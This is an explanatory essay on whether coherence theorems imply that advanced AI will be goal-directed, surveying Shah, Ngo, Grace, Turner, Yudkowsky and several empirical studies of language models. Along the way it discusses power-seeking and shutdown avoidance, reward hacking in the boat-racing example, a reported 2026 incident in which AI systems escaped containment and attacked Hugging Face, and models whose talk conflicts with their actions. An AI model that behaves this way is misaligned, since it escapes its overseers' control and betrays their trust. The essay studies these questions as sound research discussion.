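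In a deterministic world, the requirement to maximise expected utility rules out little behaviour. Without lotteries, the axioms require only a consistent ranking, and an observer can always rank whatever history the agent brings about first. Shah asked readers to imagine an AI in such a world that predicts everything perfectly. It would be no less dangerous than an AI that has to deal with chance, so a theorem about lotteries can hardly explain the danger.

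### World states and histories

Shah's construction lets utility depend on histories, not just on the state of the world at one time. The theorem applies to any set of outcomes, so it doesn't determine whether outcomes should be histories or world states.

Whether the taxi passenger is incoherent depends on what its utility is defined over. If utility depends only on where the passenger is and how much money it has, three rides leave it back in Berkeley with less money. But if utility depends on histories, the passenger may prefer a history with a round trip to one spent at home, and the fares are what it pays for the trip, so its preferences are no longer circular. No agent is then incoherent, not even Thornley's agents with preferential gaps, and Premise 1, that incoherent agents follow dominated strategies, applies to nothing.

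Shah accepted that Yudkowsky obviously had something narrower than arbitrary histories in mind. He objected that this restriction is an extra assumption, which people had treated as part of the mathematics.

A utility function over world states also can't represent some goals, as Richard Ngo (2019) showed in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. Suppose someone wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. You couldn't tell from a snapshot of the world whether they had succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

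Ngo added that the taxi trip isn't circular even if outcomes are world states, because the passenger comes back older and with new memories. No theorem requires an agent to ignore such differences. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of behaviour and that it is better to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. In a later note, he said he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for histories, were useful, but he stood by the broad argument.

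The sunburn objection seems weaker than the one about the book. Anyone who predicts behaviour has to group outcomes somehow, and a sensible grouping can give good predictions without a theorem behind it. Wei Dai, replying to Ngo, proposed grouping two histories together unless some optimisation process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. Nobody cares which random pattern a robot twitches in, so no utility function over these groups can single out its actual pattern as best.

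This blocks Shah's construction but not a simpler one in which the utility function gives every outcome the same value. Every action is then optimal, including every twitch. Ngo discusses this problem in a revised version of his post and accepts that one could rule out agents that are indifferent too often, but doing so requires another judgement that the theorem doesn't supply.

Later papers have generally accepted Shah's point. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility maximisation can trivially describe any behaviour if the utility function is defined over histories. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which draws on Shah, Ngo and Bales, adds that even an "agent" that does nothing maximises some utility function, and that stronger results require limits on which utility functions are allowed.

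### What Shah does not claim

Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed AI, because people have goals and want help with them, and because goal-directed systems can find solutions nobody has thought of. These reasons concern people and engineering rather than coherence, and he wanted anyone worried about AI to argue from them openly. He made an exception for a system that explicitly stores a utility function and maximises it. Such a function has to be fairly simple, and he expected simple ones to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

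He argued that intelligence without goals is possible in principle, since a machine might contain an excellent model of how the world will develop and never use it to choose an action. He agreed that nobody would build such a machine. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and Yudkowsky, in a 2026 comment, disagree with him on a separate question, whether the pressures on real systems lead them to have goals even though the theorems do not show that they must.

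Shah later changed "do not imply" in his title to "do not entail", and *Absolutist AI* (2023) cites the post under the new title. "Entail" suits the argument better because, in everyday English, evidence can imply something without proving it, and Shah objects only to the claim of proof.

### Goals as a premise

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, accepted Shah's main point but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed otherwise. Kosoy read the argument as starting from an agent that already has goals and concluding that expected utility is the right mathematical model for it.

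Yudkowsky had been more careful elsewhere than the simplest version of the argument suggests. Wei Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had limited the prediction to highly optimised agents and had described how a powerful AI might fail to be one. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimisation pressure. But being highly optimised is not the same as having goals, and the talk's conclusion is about advanced agents in general. In reply to criticism like Dai's, Shah said that, whatever Yudkowsky meant, readers came away believing that the theorems imply goal-directed agents.

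Kosoy's reading avoids Shah's objection, but the argument can no longer show that advanced AI will have goals, because it assumes them. Thornley's objection still applies, since an agent can pursue goals and have gaps in its preferences. Kosoy also agreed that, without further constraints, we learn little from knowing that a goal-directed agent maximises expected utility. Unlike Shah, Kosoy concluded from this that researchers should look for better assumptions with which to study such agents.

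### Resources and counterfactual choices

Wentworth thought that Shah's slogan, that all behaviour maximises expected utility, had misled people. He argued that it is true only if one chooses a trivial notion of outcomes and resources, and that under a sensible notion coherence has implications that could turn out false. His example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which has limited energy for finding food. Suppose it spends three units of energy on a morsel in one place and passes up an equal morsel elsewhere that would take two. Like Alice with her apples and oranges, it is wasting resources, and no reasonable utility function over food and energy explains its behaviour.

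He added that the appeal to histories works less well when we know what a system would do in other situations. If the taxi passenger likes round trips, for example, it should be willing to pay three fares for a single ticket covering the whole loop. If it buys each ride separately but refuses that ticket, a liking for round trips is a poor explanation of its behaviour.

Shah agreed with nearly all of this. He said coherence has content if there is some resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake but that affects things it does value, or if one knows the agent's counterfactual behaviour. But the argument he was attacking starts only from the premise that an AI is intelligent, and nobody can work out from that what it would do with a round-trip ticket. Wentworth called this a fair answer. Their exchange supports using coherence to study a particular system whose resources one can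 identify, but not to make the talk's predictions about machines that nobody has built yet.

### Goals as the shortest explanation

Another way to exclude the twitching robot is to ask whether modelling it as a maximiser helps predict its behaviour. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as a maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot's behaviour. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of each possible movement and picks the highest-scoring movement would be longer and no more accurate, so the robot is not goal-directed by this definition. The choice of programming language affects the comparison only by a fixed amount.

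Fernandez also gives a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximiser is your best way of predicting it. You could predict a chess program's next move by tracing its code by hand, but it usually works better to ask what you would play if you wanted to win. He expects the same of most systems more intelligent than we are, and such systems would tend to seek computing power and avoid being switched off.

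Shah replied that this describes our ignorance as much as the system. Many of his relatives, he said, understand their laptops best as pursuing some goal, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. The reply works against the looser version but not, it seems, against the stricter one about programs, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on what its owner knows. Another commenter raised a practical drawback of the stricter version. To check whether an AI design fits it, one has to work out how the AI would behave, and by then one can probably tell directly whether it would deceive people.

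*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies a related idea. For a given utility function, it models how agents of every level of competence would behave, and scores a policy by how well the best of these models predicts it. If the utility function assigns +1 for reaching a piece of cheese and −1 otherwise, a policy that avoids the cheese as reliably as possible can score as high as one that always finds it. But Shah's robot would get the highest possible score for the utility function he built from its twitches, because a perfectly competent maximiser of that function would do exactly what the robot does. The measure is informative only if someone restricts the utility functions beforehand.

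### Counting utility functions

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on when AI systems seek power, asked what most utility functions favour. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different utilities can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best outcome requires staying on. Turner and his colleagues proved general theorems of this kind, in which most ways of reassigning the utilities favour keeping options open.

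Turner then connected these theorems with coherence. Each coherent set of preferences corresponds to a utility function, so the same proportions hold for preferences. Learning that an agent is coherent can therefore be evidence about what it will do. In the example, a machine that chose between its two buttons at random would stay on half the time, while a coherent machine with randomly assigned utilities would stay on three-quarters of the time.

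The effect disappears for utility functions over histories, which supports Shah. The standard formalism records an action at every step, even if the machine is off and the action does nothing. With two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences of actions, and 512 begin with switching off. Neither first move leaves more histories open, so a random utility function over histories is equally likely to favour either. Turner concluded that we can't infer anything about what an agent will do from its coherence over histories.

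When the outcomes are states, the prediction depends on how one counts them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most utility functions favour going there. In the example above, dividing "off" into nine such states gives a 75% chance that the best outcome is among them, so the machine now tends to switch itself off.

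One could reply that an intelligent machine would see that the nine states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it gives up the assumption that every reassignment of utilities counts equally, which the original result also needed. He also objects that an agent acts on the utilities it has, not on rearrangements of them. The counts matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements, which depends on how people design and train it. Turner acknowledged that real reward functions may not be random draws as his theorems assume, but he thought the theorems still reveal a good deal about the pressures that optimisation creates.

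## Whether training makes AI systems coherent

Premise 2, that a sufficiently advanced agent will not follow dominated strategies, is a prediction about what people will build, so no theorem can settle it. Yudkowsky defends it most carefully in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website he helped to found. He assumes that every violation of coherence corresponds to a dominated choice. He argues that if people can predict a violation in advance, finding the better alternative can't take much computing, so sufficiently strong and general optimisation should already have removed the violation. Optimisation here includes training, natural selection and a machine's attempts to improve itself.

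As in his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky predicts only that people will be unable to name a particular mistake a highly optimised agent will make, not that the agent will be perfect. Go shows why the optimisation has to be general as well as strong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, and people could learn its method and win with it too. KataGo had become strong by playing against itself, but those games seldom produced the positions in which it blunders, so, like Omohundro's bird at the car bumper, it had a flaw that its past hadn't exposed.

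In reinforcement learning, the kind of training most relevant here, a system tries actions, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for delivering a parcel, and each step it takes reduces that reward by 1%. If it first goes round a 30-step loop, it earns only 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, of what it would have earned otherwise, so training makes it less likely to enter the loop. But if the grader checks only that the parcel arrives by evening, the loop doesn't lower the score, and training may not remove it.

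Training removes waste as the grader measures it, which may differ from what anyone else would consider waste. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Clark and Amodei (2016) describe a program trained to play a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

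### Reasons for an agent to reform

Grace argues that incoherent agents tend to change, and that the change probably makes them more goal-directed. Shah had shown that every behaviour fits some utility function, even a robot's random twitching. Grace replies that coherence can make a behaviour much less likely without ruling it out. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually wants and believes, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it.

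She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes the upgrade was for. If the program likes accepting offers, it has done nothing wrong by its own standards. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it decides.

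Grace uses a comparison of two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to illustrate how a program could have preferences that are distinct from its behaviour. One couple is happy to stay parked. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

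An incoherent agent that becomes coherent could in principle end up behaving in any way, since any behaviour is coherent for some agent. Grace expects it to stay close to where it started. Her example is a creature that is indifferent between trading ten blue balls for a red one, trading fifteen, or trading any number in between. She thinks it more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a passion for riding dolphins, or for one particular sequence of red and blue purchases. An agent that stops working against itself also gets more done. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans wastes much of its effort, even if none of the executives means to undo the others' work.

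The ball example is weaker than it looks. A creature that has no preference between buying the ball and keeping its money at $15, and still has none when the price drops to $12, has a preferential gap. Petersen's proof shows that an agent with such gaps can avoid losses without closing them, so the pressure to settle on one price would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the creature's owner. Grace notes that if an AI pays $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays and its owner would never pay $13, the AI may be coherent, but the two together are wasting money, so the owner has a reason to change it.

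She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. She worked through only one of three possible routes to coherence, in which the agent corrects itself. In the other two, its makers correct it or coherent agents outcompete it.

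Shah accepted most of this. In the comments on Grace's post, the two distinguished weak goals, which draw an agent towards something at least some of the time, from strong goals, which it pursues consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that an agent with weak goals has a reason to develop strong ones, though he didn't know how powerful this effect is. His objection was to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from a store of coded knowledge, wouldn't care about anything, and at best questionable that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary of the debate that Shah approved, says that there is "non-zero pressure" towards coherence if a system already has some minimal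 goal-directedness.

More fundamentally, Ngo thought the claim that agents have reason to become expected utility maximisers was unclear rather than false, because nobody knew what it meant for a real system. He compared utility to the health points of a computer game character, who dies when they reach zero. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a proof that doctors should allocate care as if patients had health points would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a system might help doctors set priorities, but not that it would help anyone understand a liver.

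Ngo also noticed that Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent but, in a footnote, tentatively identifies them by whether they favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a matter of behaviour. Her example of the parked cars still works despite this objection, because an observer who can't look inside could offer both couples a lift to the sea and learn which couple is arguing. But the example doesn't show how to run such a test on a neural network when nobody can list in advance what it might want.

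### What outcome-graded training removes

Yudkowsky answered Shah in a 2026 comment under the original post, restating the taxi example with fruit and penny trades. He wrote that circular strategies will score badly in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes. He argued that natural selection works the same way, so animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. He also addressed the objection that an agent might simply prefer histories with circular trades, replying that reinforcement learning "would crush out" such preferences.

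Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Shah had argued that the second part is no use without the first, and Yudkowsky had just argued for the first by saying that developers train AI in a way that makes it care about outcomes. Byrnes thought this was a good argument and added that developers already train AI this way, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the system's answer is correct.

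Byrnes also expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. He insists on distinguishing predictions about developers from theorems because such predictions can turn out false, so people may still be able to build something safer. Another commenter called Shah's title false, arguing that people do train current systems to maximise reward, and noted that Shah himself had linked the familiar dangers to reward maximisation. Byrnes replied that "coherence arguments" had always referred to the step from caring about outcomes to acting like a utility maximiser, not to forecasts of how companies will train AI. The commenter used the term more broadly, but they seem to have mostly agreed on the substance, since neither denied that this kind of training selects for systems that get results.

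Byrnes illustrated how much depends on what agents care about with a class of unruly pupils who run a play stock market. The pupils don't care how much pretend money they end up with, but they want the ticker to show funny numbers such as 69 and 666. Prices stay inconsistent because nobody bothers to take the easy, certain profits available. The other side replied that pupils who buy at silly prices will soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever trades consistently.

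A market becomes coherent without any change in what its traders want if at least one trader makes consistent profits, even by accident, and traders who go broke have to stop. Training changes the system itself, based on a score that the developers choose. A system that loses points for its odd preferences will change, but there is no such pressure on preferences that never lower its score during training. Yudkowsky's argument therefore covers only those preferences over histories that lower the score.

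Such preferences might disappear later, when an AI rewrites itself or builds a successor. In a separate discussion, a critic of Byrnes gave the example of an AI that is averse to committing murder. It needn't give its successor the same aversion, just as someone disgusted by insects may be content to let somebody else pick them up. An AI that wants more people to be alive, however, will want its successor to want that too. Byrnes replied that a preference can carry over to a successor without being about the distant future. If an AI wants a certain person to end up with power, its best plan might be to lock them away safely, seize power and hand it over afterwards. If it wants that person to hold power continuously, this plan fails immediately, and the AI would have strong reason to build a successor with the same preference.

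When a system trains on many different tasks, a preference for one particular loop can help in at most a few environments, while trying to find out what earns a high score helps in all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction supports Yudkowsky's claim that training weeds out arbitrary preferences. However, the favoured strategy is consistent in pursuing a high score, as was the boat in the lagoon.

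Evolution is a partial parallel to training. *The Road to Wanting*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, a companion to Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, explains that many animals survived and reproduced better if they had general strategies for reaching outcomes, because these strategies could overcome a wider range of obstacles. One reply to Grace drew a more reassuring lesson from biology. Intelligent animals have several goals that they can't maximise all at once, and they usually settle for a mixture. Single-minded pursuit of one goal, as in addiction, looks like a malfunction. But a mixture can still be coherent, since a utility function can give weight to food, rest and company. The observation is therefore more relevant to what kind of utility function training would produce than to whether training produces coherence.

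Yudkowsky cited as evidence a July 2026 incident in which AI systems escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He argued that the systems would have been too incoherent to do this if training had produced arbitrary preferences over histories. The incident is good evidence that they could pursue something across many steps, but much weaker evidence that they have one utility function for everything they do.

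Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, writes that in the models of August 2026 the part that talks to users did not seem to control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who sincerely reassured the Soviets and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Such a system could be coherent within a task while its conduct conflicts with its friendly conversation, much as in Grace's second car.

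The incident also divided people over a related idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same things, such as resources. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) criticises using the idea to explain the attack, because its definition may be too vague for it to have predicted anything. Yudkowsky's claim about coherence is more definite, since it rules out a capable system that predictably repeats cycles of choices that leave it worse off. But one successful attack can't show how common such behaviour is among systems that attacked nobody.

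### Coherence in what models choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked directly for utility functions in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred, repeating each question and reversing the order of the options. They then chose an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each outcome x so that the formula below matched the models' answers as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

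P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives a probability of about 84% that the better one is preferred.

The formula fitted more capable models better, and their preferences were less often circular. Any three outcomes have eight possible patterns of preference, two of them circular, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities calculated from the prizes. In open-ended questions that didn't list the options, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

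Of all the measurements, these come closest to testing the cases of the taxi passenger and the Allais gambler, but they provide little evidence about Completeness. The models had to pick one of two options. If a model picked whichever option came first, reversing the order produced an even split, which the researchers counted as indifference. A preferential gap would produce the same split. Slightly improving one option, as in the egg and dollar example, might distinguish a gap from indifference, but a large variance in the formula could produce the same result as a gap.

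The trend could also come from imitating human text. Language models learn from text by people who mostly agree that a large sum of money is better than a small one, so a model that imitates this text more accurately will give more consistent answers, even if training never penalized it for a loss. Comparing models of different sizes can't separate this explanation from the pressure Yudkowsky describes. A better test would be to offer the same model a series of trades before and after training that scores it on outcomes.

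Stated preferences can also change with how a question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares. The answers were unstable across formats, and small changes in method could alter the results. These surveys concern culture rather than utility, but they elicit preferences in a similar way. If Yudkowsky is right about the ambassador, questionnaire answers come only from the part of the system that talks, and may not reflect what the rest of it prefers.

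Economists can test whether a shopper's purchases fit a utility function. If the shopper buys bundle A when B would have cost less, and on another day buys B when A would have cost less, no utility function that values more of each good fits both choices. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5 in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, giving it budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its choices were more consistent than those of human subjects in a parallel experiment, but some ways of wording the choice made it less consistent. This matters for Yudkowsky's claim because a trader who controls the wording of each offer might be able to exploit an agent whose preferences change with the wording.

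### Coherence in how models fail

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, uses "incoherence" for something else. If a model answers the same question many times, its average error splits into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. For a numerical answer,

average squared error = bias² + variance

and the incoherence is the variance divided by the total. Say the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, and so an incoherence of zero. A model that answers 9 half the time and 11 the other half has a squared error of 1, all of it variance, and an incoherence of 100%. The second model is never as far off as the first.

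The researchers applied versions of this measure to science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, with models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. In every setting, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on hard ones they were no better or slightly worse. The researchers concluded that size alone is unlikely to remove incoherence, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

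In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that larger models were more coherent in most of the experiments, while the paper's abstract stressed the exceptions. He also argued that the technical measure differs so much from the ordinary meaning of "incoherent" that the results don't support conclusions about how hard future systems will be to align. The second objection seems right. As the example with 13 shows, a model that made the same self-defeating trade every time would count as perfectly coherent. The measure could also give a high incoherence score to an agent that pursues one goal throughout but makes slips.

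The results still bear on Yudkowsky's claim, though less than the title suggests. A system that solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next has done worse than it could have by the grader's standard, and more computing has not fixed this. But the Arbital article predicts only that mistakes people can foresee will disappear, and nobody can foresee which attempt will fail. Repeatable errors, like KataGo's, would count against the prediction, but this measure classifies them as bias.
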